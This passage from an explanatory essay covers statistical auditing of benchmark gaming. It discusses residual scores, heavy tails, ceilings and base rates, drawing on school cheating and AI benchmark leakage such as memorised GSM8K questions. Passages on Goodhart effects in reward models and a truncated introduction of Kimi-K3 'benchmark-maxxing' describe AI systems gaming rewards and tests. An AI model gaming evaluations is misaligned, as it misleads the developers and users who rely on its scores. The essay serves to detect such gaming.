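Clean records may be hard to obtain. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four publicly available base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. One of them wrote out 80% of GSM8K's test questions with their answers, even though the questions were not in its input.

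Even if leaks haven't distorted its difficulty estimates, DualEval could miss a leak that covers most of a domain, because the leak would raise the model's estimated ability and make its correct answers look normal. An auditor could reduce this problem by estimating ability only from questions written after the model's training. The auditor would then be comparing the model's performance on older and newer questions, and would again have to allow for regression to the mean if they had picked the model for its high score on the older ones.

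## When the straight-line prediction fails at the extremes

The forward prediction requires the average companion score to rise in a straight line with x, all the way out to the flagged unit. The residual divergence score also requires companion scores to have the same spread around that line at every x, because it divides every gap by the same standard deviation. Jointly normal metrics meet both conditions. Real metrics may nearly meet them in the middle of the distribution, where most units lie, but violate them at +3.

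### Heavy tails in both metrics

Heavy-tailed distributions produce extreme values more often than the normal distribution does. A common model for two heavy-tailed metrics is the bivariate t distribution. *On the Conditional Distribution of the Multivariate t Distribution* (Ding, 2016) builds it by drawing a pair of normal scores for each unit and dividing both by the same random number, so a small divisor magnifies both scores. The degrees of freedom parameter, ν, controls how much the divisor varies, and a lower ν gives heavier tails.

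The average companion score in such a population is still r × x. But a unit with a very high x probably had a small divisor, which also magnified the scatter in its companion score. Ding proves that this multiplies the spread around the line by

√((ν + x²) / (ν + 1))

The formula uses scale units, which for a t distribution are somewhat smaller than standard deviations. With 5 degrees of freedom and x = +3, the factor is √(14/6) = 1.53, so the example's score of −2.03 becomes −2.03 / 1.53 = −1.33. The correct reference is a t distribution with ν + 1 = 6 degrees of freedom, under which about 12% of honest units score that low, compared with 2% under normality.

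This table shows what happens to an auditor who ignores the heavy tails and flags every unit below −1.96.

| Flagged score, x | Spread factor | Honest units flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 3.8% |
| +1 | 1.00 | 4.9% |
| +2 | 1.22 | 8.0% |
| +3 | 1.53 | 12% |
| +5 | 2.24 | 21% |

The factor is below 1 near the middle. *Stress testing and systemic risk measures using multivariate conditional probability* (2020) points out that the adjustment can make large deviations less or more likely, depending on x.

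To correct the residual divergence score, the auditor divides it by the factor and looks up the result in the t distribution. This requires an estimate of the degrees of freedom, ν, and that estimate depends mostly on a few extreme units. About 15% of honest units have a gap as large as the example's if ν is 3, and about 4% do if ν is 30. If the example's scores are in standard deviations instead of scale units, the share is about 10% when ν is 5.

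### Rare large errors

A misplaced decimal point can produce an extreme score on one metric without affecting the other. In that case, the average companion score may not follow a straight line.

Suppose that true scores have a variance of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 0.5 in 98% of cases and 5 in the remaining 2%. If the auditor knew that a score s contained an ordinary error, Kelley's formula would estimate the true score as s / 1.25. If the auditor knew that it contained a large error, the estimate would be s / 26, which is close to the population mean. The auditor knows neither, so the expected true score is an average of the two, weighted by how likely each kind of error is given s. At s = 5 this is

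0.016 × 4.00 + 0.984 × 0.19 = 0.25

The next table compares this with the best straight-line estimate, which uses the overall reliability of 1/1.745 = 0.57. The last column gives the share of honest units that fall below −1.96 if the auditor uses the best straight line to predict the running example's companion.

| Observed score | Chance of a large error | Expected true score | Straight-line estimate | Honest units flagged |
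|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 1.57 | 1.15 | 1% |
| 3 | 12% | 2.12 | 1.72 | 3% |
| 4 | 66% | 1.18 | 2.29 | 23% |
| 5 | 98% | 0.25 | 2.87 | 47% |

A school that scores 5 is probably worse than one that scores 2. Large errors happen only 2% of the time, but true scores near 4 are so rare that a large error is a much more likely explanation for a score of 5. Nearly half of the honest schools with that score would look suspicious because their companion scores are about average.

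The auditor should therefore check the records behind a very extreme score before comparing it with anything. A repeat measurement also helps. If a second score with an independent error is also 5, the expected true score rises from 0.25 to about 3.5, because two large errors are unlikely to be so similar.

### What the tails decide

Dawid's *Posterior Expectations for Large Observations* (1973) gives general conditions for this reversal, in which the estimate returns to the population mean as the observed score grows. Roughly, the errors must have heavier tails than the true scores. (In the example above, the estimate eventually rises again, by 1/26 of a point for each additional point of observed score, because even the large errors are normal.) O'Hagan and Pericchi, in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review such results as cases where two sources of information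 conflict and the analysis ends up rejecting one. They caution that the proofs do not cover models as complex as those analysts routinely use.

Heavy-tailed true scores have the opposite effect. Meeden proved in 1977 that, for a family of error distributions that includes the normal, how fast the estimate grows at high scores depends on the tail of the true-score distribution. Suppose true scores follow a double exponential distribution with a variance of 1, and errors are normal with a variance of 0.25. Very high scores then shrink by a constant 0.35 rather than by 20%, so a score of 5 gives an estimate of about 4.65, compared with 4.0 from Kelley's formula. In such a population, an auditor who uses the straight line will predict companion scores that are too low for exceptional units and miss some real anomalies.

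*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), a paper on Goodhart's law, reaches similar conclusions about the reward models used to train language models. It treats each response's reward as a true value plus an independent error and keeps only the responses whose reward exceeds a threshold. If the errors are light-tailed and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the remaining responses grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values have much lighter tails, that average falls back to the average across all responses. The rewards from two real reward models looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests but does not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

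Heavy-tailed errors can even reverse the ranking among top scorers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, consider true values between 0 and 1 with errors that follow a power law, a distribution in which an error that exceeds some high level exceeds it by an amount proportional to that level. Suppose a unit needs a score of 10 to enter the top group, and errors overshoot by two-thirds of the level on average:

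- A unit with a true value of 1 needs an error of at least 9. It overshoots by 6 on average, so its average score is 16.
- A unit with a true value of 0 needs an error of at least 10. It overshoots by 6.67 on average, so its average score is 16.67.

The worse unit has the higher average score, so scores and true values are negatively correlated within the top group. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that with normal errors, this correlation instead declines very slowly toward zero.

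These results assume that errors are unrelated to true values. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption. If true values and errors are jointly normal and true values vary more than errors, selecting higher scores still raises the average true value. In a heavy-tailed example where low true values tend to come with large errors, the average true value falls toward its minimum instead of the population mean. A similar problem could arise if the worst schools also kept the worst records. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case in which errors average zero and have the same variance at every true value. Equal precision, which classical test theory assumes, is therefore not enough to prevent the problem, because the shape of the tail can still differ.

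### Ceilings and saturation

A companion score at its maximum cannot rise any further, however good the unit is. Suppose that reference models average 82% on a companion benchmark, with a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.90 with the flagged benchmark. For a model at x = +3, the line predicts

82 + 0.90 × 3 × 10 = 109%

The residual standard deviation is 4.4 points, so a perfect score of 100% has a residual divergence score of −2.06. An auditor using a cut-off of −1.96 would therefore flag a model with a perfect score.

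A ceiling on test scores can also hide a gap. If the running example's science test were so easy that the top half of schools all got full marks, the example school would be one of them. Refitting the line to these results would change the school's residual divergence score from −2.03 to −0.87.

Many AI benchmarks are now close to this point. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Test conditions can also determine whether a model reaches the ceiling. OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive reasoning benchmark, but the model scored only 62.7% with the benchmark's standard testing software (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). An auditor should compare scores only if they come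 from the same setup.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap, so the index approaches 1 when the top models are nearly tied. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, but keeping the questions private made no clear difference.

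The count depends on a cautious choice by Akhtar and colleagues, who replace the number of questions with its square root so that large tests do not dominate the index. If the top five models on a 1,000-question benchmark score between 93% and 95%, the index is 0.89, which counts as high, but using all 1,000 questions would make it 0.03. The index can also be high when all the top models do badly. Such a benchmark has no ceiling problem, though it may still be a poor companion because its scores are noisy or too similar, as with range restriction.

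### Logits and ranks

The usual remedy for a ceiling is to stretch the scale near the maximum. The logit of a score p is

log(p / (1 − p))

The logit is 0 at 50%, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%. It rises by 0.70 from 98% to 99%, more than the 0.41 increase from 50% to 60%.

The logit is appropriate if scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes this shape by treating each benchmark's score as a logistic function of the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The logit of the score is then a linear function of capability, so two benchmarks' logits are linearly related even when their percentages are not.

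The logit can also make the spread of residuals more even. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which estimates AI models' capabilities to build a price index, fits a single residual standard deviation of 0.449 on the logit scale for all benchmarks. One standard deviation either way covers 39% to 61% around a prediction of 50%, but only 85% to 93% around a prediction of 90%.

But the logit transformation magnifies sampling error near the ceiling. On a test with 200 questions, the standard error of the logit is 0.14 at a score of 50% and 0.71 at 99%. A perfect score has an infinite logit, so analysts limit the range of scores before transforming them. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) treats scores below 0.5% as 0.5% and scores above 99.5% as 99.5%.

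The true ceiling may also be below 100%, because some of a benchmark's official answers are wrong. A score of 94% has a logit of 2.75, but if only 95% is achievable, the score is 98.9% of the maximum and its logit is 4.54. Similarly, the floor is about 25% on questions with four options, because a model can get that score by guessing randomly. An analyst who can estimate these limits should rescale the scores between them before taking logits.

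Rank transformations make fewer assumptions. The analyst replaces each score with its percentile and then with the matching value from a normal distribution, which makes any consistently rising relationship easier to compare with a straight line. But ranks discard the distances between scores, so a model far ahead of its rivals gets the same rank as one barely ahead. Under a common version of the method, the top model gets a value of +3 only in a pool of about 370 or more, so the method cannot represent a score that extreme in a small pool.

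Neither transformation can separate models that all score 100%, but a harder companion metric or finer scoring of the existing one can. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026), the top ten agents on ALE-Bench differ in contest score but tie when scored only on whether they beat the median human. When Hu reran a benchmark of command-line tasks, models with the same pass rates differed more than tenfold on the underlying quantity that the tests discarded. An auditor should ask for that quantity, such as running time or contest score, before abandoning a saturated companion metric.

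The written record of how a model solved each task may also help. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether AI judges could predict performance on hard questions from correct solutions to easy ones. Comparing solutions in pairs cut the average squared error to about a fifth of what it was when assuming that every new model matched the average of the older ones. But the method underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025, because it was based on models that solved problems differently.

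### Mixed populations

A single line can be wrong for every group in a mixed population, and new kinds of model are one example of this. Suppose half of the schools teach mathematics and science together, and the two subjects have a correlation of 0.90. In the other half, separate departments teach them, and the correlation is 0.22. If both groups have the same means and standard deviations, the pooled correlation is 0.56, as in the running example.

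| At x = +3 | Expected companion score | Residual standard deviation | Honest units flagged by pooled line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint teaching | 2.70 | 0.44 | Almost none |
| Separate departments | 0.66 | 0.98 | 27% |
| Pooled line | 1.68 | 0.83 | 13% |

The pooled line wrongly flags many schools with separate departments and misses anomalies among joint-teaching schools. A joint-teaching school with a science score of +1 has a divergence score of only −0.82 when measured from the pooled line, but −3.9 when compared with other joint-teaching schools. About one honest school in 20,000 would score that low.

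Differences in group means can also mislead. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark but worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images, while several Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The paper calls this weak evidence that the companies optimized for different abilities.

Suppose that one company's models average +0.5 in coding and −0.5 on image tasks, while a second company's have the reverse pattern. Within each company, the slope is 0.56 and both scores have a standard deviation of 1. For a model at +3 in coding, the expected image score is 0.90 at the first company and 2.46 at the second. If the companies contribute equally many models, the pooled line predicts only 0.75, less than either. An image score of 0 looks ordinary against the pooled line, but at the second company only about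 one in 700 models with honest scores would score that low.

As with model generations, the auditor should give each group its own mean and, with enough data, its own slope. Differences in slope matter more the further x is from the mean, so the auditor should check for them even if the pooled line fits well in the middle.

### Checking the line

The auditor can find many of these problems by plotting honest units' residuals against x and calculating the residuals' average and standard deviation within bands of x. If the average drifts away from zero, the relationship is curved, and if the standard deviation grows with x, the usual score exaggerates gaps at the extremes. Separate clusters in the plot suggest that the units come from different groups.

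The bands that matter most contain the fewest units. Among 3,000 schools with normally distributed scores, about 68 are more than two standard deviations above the mean, and four are more than three above. If the residuals are normal, 68 schools are enough to estimate the residual standard deviation to within about 20%. With four schools, the 95% interval runs from about half the estimate to nearly four times it.

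A good overall fit is little evidence that the line predicts well at the extremes. *On Regression in Extreme Regions* (Clémençon, Huet and Sabourin, 2024) notes that errors at extreme values hardly affect the average error because such values are rare. If squared errors were four times as large above +2 as elsewhere, the average squared error would rise by only 7%.

Quantile regression doesn't assume constant spread. It estimates a chosen percentile of the companion score at each x, rather than the average. For the 2.5th percentile, the analyst fits the line or curve that minimizes the weighted total vertical distance to the data, with a weight of 0.975 for points below it and 0.025 for points above it. This gives the lower limit of the 95% prediction range. For the bivariate t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, that limit is −1.41 at x = +3, compared with 0.06 under normality. But estimating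 a low percentile requires many units. Of the 68 schools above +2, only one or two should fall below the 2.5th percentile.

Local fits use only units with similar flagged scores, so a bend elsewhere cannot distort the prediction. A plain average of nearby units would still be biased at the edge of the data. If the running example's line holds, schools above +2, whose average x is 2.37, have an average companion score of 1.33, well below the 1.68 expected at +3. Fitting a line to these 68 schools removes that bias, but the estimated average companion score at +3 then has a 95% margin of error of about 0.42. A line fitted to all 3,000 schools has a margin of 0.09 if the relationship is straight.

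Clémençon and colleagues also fit their model to only the most extreme units, but they predict from the direction of the predictors, meaning the mix of high and low scores, rather than their size. Their guarantees require heavy-tailed predictors, a bounded outcome and a relationship that becomes stable at the extremes. With a single flagged metric whose scores are all positive, there is only one direction, so the method predicts the same companion score for every extreme unit. It is more useful when an auditor has several flagged metrics.

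All these methods need honest units near the flagged one. In a pool of a dozen comparable AI models with normally distributed scores, the expected number above +2 is only 0.3, so the auditor has to assume a shape for the relationship at +3. It is sensible to calculate the result under more than one plausible shape. For the gap in the running example, the share was 2% under joint normality and 12% under the t distribution, and a dozen models are too few to show which is right.

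## What a large gap says about gaming

A school's science score can fall far below its prediction without any gaming. The school may have had bad luck on the science test, its students may really be better at mathematics than at science, or the format of one test may suit them better. An auditor has to weigh these explanations against the possibility that the school gamed the mathematics test.

For an honest school, a gap of 1.68 divides on average in the same proportions as the residual variance calculated earlier:

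| Source | Average part of the gap |
|---|---|
| Bad luck in science | 0.74 |
| Real difference between the subjects | 0.75 |
| Unusually good luck in mathematics | 0.19 |

The 0.74 disappears, on average, on a new science test. If a test format consistently suits a school, its effect is part of the school's true score, so it counts as a real difference here.

The format of a test can greatly change an AI model's score. Opoku and Banahene scored five models in two ways on the same 200 science questions from ARC. Qwen2.5-7B got 59% right when they counted the option it gave the highest probability as its answer, and 90% when they asked it to write the letter of its answer. OLMo-2-7B gained only 15 points from the same change. On GSM8K, allowing longer answers and accepting a second answer format raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 71% to 93%, but SmolLM2-1.7B's only from 47.5% to 48.5%. Because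 the effect varies so much between models, subtracting the average difference between two formats would not remove it.

### The dispute over ability–achievement gaps

The regression method of diagnosing learning disabilities compares a child's achievement with the achievement that IQ predicts, and psychologists have argued about what the difference, or residual, means. Van den Broeck (2002) called the method invalid in *The Misconception of the Regression-Based Discrepancy Operationalization*. A learning disability is supposed to involve achieving less than one's ability allows, but Van den Broeck argued that the residual largely reflects causes specific to achievement.

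The algebra partly supports this. A residual is uncorrelated with the predictor, and its correlation with the outcome is √(1 − r²), which is 0.78 at Wisconsin's default correlation of 0.62. If IQ and achievement correlated at only 0.30, the figure would be 0.95, and the residual would nearly duplicate the achievement score. At that correlation, a child with an IQ of 130 would have an expected achievement score of 109. An actual score of 100 would be only 0.63 residual standard deviations below expectation, although many parents would see a 30-point gap.

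Willson and Reynolds defended the method in the same issue of the *Journal of Learning Disabilities*, on statistical and theoretical grounds. In *Will the Real Discrepant Learning Disability Please Stand Up?* (2002), Van den Broeck replied that they had misread the statistical models. Van den Broeck blamed the regression adjustment itself, which is largest when the correlation is low, but conceded that the method validly measures a component of achievement unrelated to intelligence.

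That concession covers most of what an auditor needs, because the residual measures how unusual a companion score is among honest units with the same flagged score. Van den Broeck's criticism applies when the auditor treats the residual as a measure of how much a school inflated its mathematics score. In the running example, the residual has a correlation of 0.83 with the science score and zero with the mathematics score, so a low residual by itself mainly reflects the science score.

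*The regression-based discrepancy definition of learning disability* (Cahan, Fono and Nirel, 2012) examines two other weaknesses. The strength of the prediction affects how many children the method identifies, and the choice of predictor affects which ones. For example, a fixed cut-off of 1.5 standard deviations below predicted achievement selects about 5% of children if the correlation is 0.40, but 2% if it is 0.70. Dividing the gap by the residual standard deviation, as the residual divergence score does, removes this difference in percentages.

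Which schools get flagged also depends on the choice of predictor. Suppose an auditor could predict science scores from either mathematics or reading, and every pair of the three subjects has a correlation of 0.5612. The residuals from the two predictions would have a correlation of 0.80, but only about 43% of the honest schools flagged by one would also be flagged by the other. Taylor and colleagues found similar disagreement when they swapped achievement tests. This is another reason to choose the flagged metric before looking at the scores.

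### Rival causes and rare conditions

In *An Evaluation of the Regression Discrepancy Method*, Shepard judged the method the best available way to quantify a learning disability but "seriously deficient" as the only criterion. The version Shepard evaluated predicts achievement from ability, grade and sex, and flags the lowest 10% of children at each level of ability. Some of these children have a learning disability, but others have missed a lot of school, followed an unusual curriculum, lost interest or did poorly on the day of the test.

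School counsellors had used the same calculation for 20 years to find "underachievers", whom they assumed to lack motivation. The same residual therefore led to different treatments depending on who calculated it. Specialists were supposed to identify the real cases afterwards, but Shepard found almost no evidence that they could. A review of the ten tests they used most often had concluded that none reliably distinguished children with learning disabilities from other children.

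This problem is worse when the trait being tested for is rare. In Shepard's hypothetical example, 5% of children have a learning disability and the test flags 5%, with three errors (wrong flags or misses) for every correct identification. Out of 100 children, the test correctly flags two, wrongly flags three and misses three. Flagging 10% at the same ratio would find three of the five but wrongly flag seven others. A looser cut-off therefore misses fewer children with a disability but wrongly flags more without one, and only a better test reduces both errors.

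Shepard required the same pattern to appear on a new pair of tests, given at a different time. Shepard did not accept a retest of only one, because the score that the analyst kept might have caused the gap. For honest schools, the forward prediction already allows for luck in the flagged score, so retesting the companion alone can be informative. But Shepard's rule is right when the auditor suspects the flagged score itself, because a new science test leaves a gamed mathematics score in place.

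Shepard also wanted specialists to record their judgments separately before discussing a case, because a team seeking agreement tends to overlook conflicting evidence. An investigator who knows that a school has a residual of −2.03 may likewise judge its answer sheets to be more suspicious than they are.

The simpler method remains in use despite the debate. *The Use of Cognitive Tests in the Assessment of Dyslexia* (2023) reports that the most common procedure is still to subtract an achievement score from an IQ score, usually requiring a gap of one to two standard deviations.

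### Honest specialisation in AI models

AI companies have different priorities, so their models can have different strengths without any gaming. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for such differences with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variance across models. Each later step finds the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variance and is uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

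Epoch AI used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. It took each model's best result across reasoning settings, converted the scores to logits and filled in missing ones from the five nearest neighbours. The largest component captured about half the variance, and the benchmarks that contributed most to it had positive weights, so Epoch AI interprets it as general capability.

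The next component had large positive weights on tests of AI agents on tasks such as operating a computer or doing office work, and negative weights on two vision benchmarks and FrontierMath Tier 4. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models from Anthropic and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI models, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". An auditor who flagged one of those Claude models for its computer-use score and chose a vision benchmark as the companion should have expected a gap.

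The evidence for this component is modest. Epoch AI compared the components with those from random data of the same shape and found Claudiness only "borderline significant". Filling in missing scores may also have exaggerated it. If a Claude model's nearest neighbours are other Claude models, the filled-in scores make the family look more alike than it is. Still, the pattern fits Anthropic's focus on agentic coding, and Epoch AI thinks the company probably intended it.

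The reason general capability explains so much of the variation in scores affects how suspicious a large gap is. If one underlying ability drives performance on every task, large gaps should be rare without gaming. If developers have to train each skill separately, they can easily neglect one, so large gaps should be more common even without gaming. Epoch AI considers Claudiness weak evidence that developers have to train skills separately.

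*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found both a general ability and more specific ones in a much larger data set, covering more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. A statistical model with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark predicted held-out answers with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for a general factor alone. Information about who submitted a model explained about 9% of the variance relevant to rankings, more than its architecture or type of deployment. Hardy and colleagues caution that this figure mixes documentation habits, sources and unknown differences in training. Honest specialisation and gaming could both contribute to it.

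To distinguish gaming from a narrow but real skill, the auditor can choose a companion metric that tests the same skill with new questions. A model that is good at agentic coding should do well on unfamiliar agentic coding tasks even if it does badly on vision, while one trained to exploit a particular benchmark should do worse on both.

### Calculating the probability of gaming

The probability that a school gamed its scores depends on how common gaming is and how it changes the scores. Suppose gaming adds exactly 2 to a school's mathematics score and leaves science unchanged. Then the example school, with +3 in mathematics and 0 in science, either earned its +3 honestly or would have scored +1 without gaming.

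In a normal distribution, scores near +1 are e^((3² − 1²)/2), or about 55, times as common as scores near +3. The mathematics score alone therefore multiplies the odds of gaming by about 55.

The science score adds to this. An honest school at +3 should average +1.68 in science, while a school that would have scored +1 should average +0.56. Both kinds of school vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.83. A score of 0 is 2.03 standard deviations below the honest average but only 0.68 below the other, so it multiplies the odds of gaming by

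e^((2.03² − 0.68²)/2) ≈ 6

If 2% of all schools game the test, the odds of gaming start at 0.02/0.98 = 0.020. The mathematics score raises them to 1.11, a probability of 53%. The science score then raises them to 7.0, a probability of 87.5%. If only 0.1% of schools game the test, the probability is 5% after the mathematics score and 26% after both.

The 2% has to be the rate of gaming among all schools. If the auditor instead knows that 2% of schools *scoring +3* have gamed the test, that figure already accounts for the mathematics score. The auditor then applies only the factor of 6 and gets a probability of 11%. Treating this 2% as the rate for all schools would count the mathematics score twice and make the probability of gaming look much higher than it is.

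Real base rates are hard to find. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4–5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year. With a base rate of 4.5%, the probability in the example would be 94%. But cheating in Chicago responded strongly to small changes in incentives, so a rate from one school system may be badly wrong for another.

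The next table changes one assumption at a time, keeping the scores at +3 and 0.

| Assumption | Factor from companion | Probability if 2% game | Probability if 0.1% game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.3 | 87.5% | 26% |
| Gaming adds 1 | 3.2 | 44% | 4% |
| Gaming adds 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 | 6.8 | 87% | 25% |
| Observed correlation of 0.30 | 1.5 | 62% | 8% |
| Observed correlation of 0.80 | 1,200 | Over 99% | 99% |
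| Heavy tails (t distribution, ν = 5, in scale units) | 2.9 | 43% | 4% |
| Gaming also adds 1.12 to the companion | 1.0 | 53% | 5% |

The probability of gaming depends on the average gain from gaming, but hardly on whether the gain varies between schools. At a base rate of 2%, heavy tails halve the probability, mostly because they make an honest +3 less rare. Under these assumptions, a more strongly correlated companion metric can settle whether a school gamed its score. With a correlation of 0.80, honest schools at +3 should average +2.4 on the companion, and a companion score of 0 would be four residual standard deviations too low.

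A companion score that matches the prediction makes gaming by a school less likely but does not rule it out. At a base rate of 2%, a science score of +1.68 multiplies the odds of gaming by 0.40, which lowers the probability from 53% to 31%. A science score of +1.12, halfway between the two averages, leaves the odds unchanged, and each standard unit below that multiplies them by about 5.

The calculation also assumes that every honest school comes from the same normal population. Suppose that another 2% of schools have an outstanding mathematics department, which adds 2 to their mathematics score and nothing to science. These schools have the same pattern of scores as the ones that game the test. The probability of gaming then falls from 87.5% to 47%, and if 10% of schools have such a department, it falls to 16%. More companion metrics would not help if the department affects none of them,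 so the auditor would need evidence on which the two groups differ.

### Gaming that also raises the companions

When gaming changes both scores, the residual changes by

change in y − r × change in x

If a school adds 2 to its mathematics score and 0.5612 × 2 = 1.12 to its science score, its residual stays the same. The residual therefore doesn't reveal gaming that raises the companion metric a little over half as much as the flagged one. If gaming raises the companion by more than that, the school looks better than an honest one. With a correlation of 0.30, a gain of only 0.6 in science would hide the same gain of 2 in mathematics.

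Shepard described the opposite problem. A child with a reading disability may do badly on a written ability test as well as on the achievement test, so the gap disappears and the method classifies the child as a slow learner.

Opoku and Banahene ran their leaked-question experiment on four AI models, with four random seeds each, to measure how much of a leak's effect spreads to a companion metric. Leaking questions raised accuracy by an average of 25 points on the leaked wording and 19 points on rewordings the models had never seen, relative to questions that were not leaked. An audit that compares the two wordings would detect only the 6-point difference. Opoku and Banahene estimate that such an audit would miss 76% of the effect, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%.

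New questions are therefore a safer companion than rewordings, as ConStat's experiments also suggested.

Rewording a question can itself make it easier or harder. Opoku and Banahene's audit method, CleanScore, accounts for this with negative controls, which are comparisons that a leak cannot have affected. They wrote 60 mathematics and 40 science questions that had never been public, then reworded them in the same way as the benchmark questions. Any gap in scores between the original and reworded control questions must come from the rewording or from chance.

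The method subtracts the control gap from the benchmark gap. It then widens the interval around that difference by a margin called the transport radius, in case rewording affects the two sets of questions differently. For example, Phi-3-mini did 1.8 points better on the original GSM8K questions than on the rewordings, and 0.8 points better on the original control questions than on theirs. With a margin of 2 points, the interval for the effect of a leak is about −11 to +13 points.

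The margin matters because nobody can check the assumption directly. In simulations with 800 questions per set and a true mismatch of 5 points, the interval contained the correct value 44.5% of the time with no margin and almost always with a 5-point margin.

Opoku and Banahene applied the method to five public models on two benchmarks and flagged none of the ten combinations. This is weak evidence that the models are free of leaks, because the rule would detect a planted ten-point advantage only 5% to 11% of the time. The small control sets were part of the reason. One model scored 8.8 points lower on the original science control questions than on their rewordings. Treating that noisy figure as exact would have led them to falsely report a leak worth 5 to 15 points. Opoku and Banahene recommend control sets at least as large as the sample of benchmark questions.

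### Cheating teachers in Chicago

Evidence other than score levels can change the probability of gaming much more than another companion metric can. Suppose a pattern in the answer sheets is ten times as common in schools that game a test as in honest schools with the same scores. Finding it in the example school would raise the probability of gaming from 26% to 77%.

Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Catching Cheating Teachers*, tested this approach in Chicago. They first estimated how likely each pupil was to give each answer, based on past scores and background. They then looked for four signs of tampering:

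- a block of consecutive questions on which many pupils gave the same unlikely answers
- unusually similar answers across the class as a whole
- a few questions on which pupils' answers were far more similar than on the rest
- pupils who missed easy questions but got hard ones right, compared with others who had the same total

In spring 2002, the school district retested 117 classrooms three to four weeks after the official test. It used a different version of the test, and its own staff guarded the answer sheets. The sample included classes with both large gains and suspicious answers, classes with only one of the two, four classes reported in anonymous tips, and randomly chosen classes.

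Pupils usually gain about 15 points in a year. These are the changes between the official reading test and the retest, except that the figure for random classes combines reading and mathematics:

| Classes | Average change on retest |
|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | −16.2 |
| Suspicious answers only | −8.8 |
| Anonymous tips | −6.8 |
| Large gains only | Slight rise |
| Randomly chosen | −2.3 |

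The classes with large gains but ordinary answers are the most useful comparison, because regression to the mean should lower their scores too. In reading, they had gained less than the most suspicious classes, so the comparison is not perfectly fair. In mathematics, the two groups had gained about the same, but the suspicious classes lost more than 10 points on the retest while the others lost 3.3. Regression to the mean and lower effort on a test that did not count should have affected both groups, so they cannot easily explain the difference.

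In reading, over 80% of the most suspicious classes lost more than 7 points on the retest, while no class with large gains and ordinary answers lost that much. The retests led the district to investigate 29 classrooms.

An audit that started from extreme scores would have missed some of the cheating. The classes flagged only for suspicious answers had gained little more than average on the official test. Measured by the retest, they had gained only 7.8 points for the year. Jacob and Levitt think the teachers of these classes had taught badly and cheated to hide it.

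Large gains also helped determine which classes counted as most suspicious. Jacob and Levitt acknowledge that this biased their selection toward classes with large real gains, so honest classes that the method wrongly suspected were probably among the best. Their earlier method avoided this by also using the following year's scores, but this time those did not yet exist.

### AI models that recite the test

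ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a base model, wrote out 80% of GSM8K's test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reported this in November 2026, after a search covering four base models and 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a test question and let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another question as leaked only if the model reproduced it in full, with its options or context and the official answer.

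ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base also reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval with their official solutions, and copied a misspelling of "example". Neither luck nor specialisation plausibly explains this. However, the search can produce innocent matches. All four models appeared to leak 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, which the researchers attribute to that benchmark's pairs of nearly identical sentences.

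They then recalculated each model's average score with every leaked question marked wrong:

| Model | Original average | Leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE lost 16.6 points and fell from first place to last. That loss does not measure how much the leak inflated its score, because ERNIE was rescored rather than retested, and a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorized.

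On GSM8K, ERNIE's score fell from 91.21 to 17.21 when only the 19.9% of questions that had not leaked could earn credit. It therefore answered 17.21/19.9 = 86% of those questions correctly. If they were a fair sample of clean questions, the leak added about 5 points to the original score, far less than the 74-point drop. But some may not be clean, since the model could have trained on questions that it did not recite word for word. A new set of questions would give a better estimate.

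Companion benchmarks might not have exposed this leak, because ERNIE also reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a science benchmark, and 35% of GPQA-Main, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its original scores of 91 on GSM8K and 99 on OpenBookQA would have seemed to support each other.

If a model recites test questions, that is strong evidence that they were in its training data. But the developer may have put them there deliberately or collected them from the web by accident, and an auditor who intends to accuse someone of gaming the test needs to know which.

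### Kimi-K3 and the imaginary grader

LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, from July 2026, examines both a gap between benchmark scores and evidence from the model's written reasoning. Kimi-K3, an openly available model, had coding scores comparable to the leading models' at the time, but it performed at about the level of the older Claude Opus 4.6 on LatchBio's biology benchmarks.

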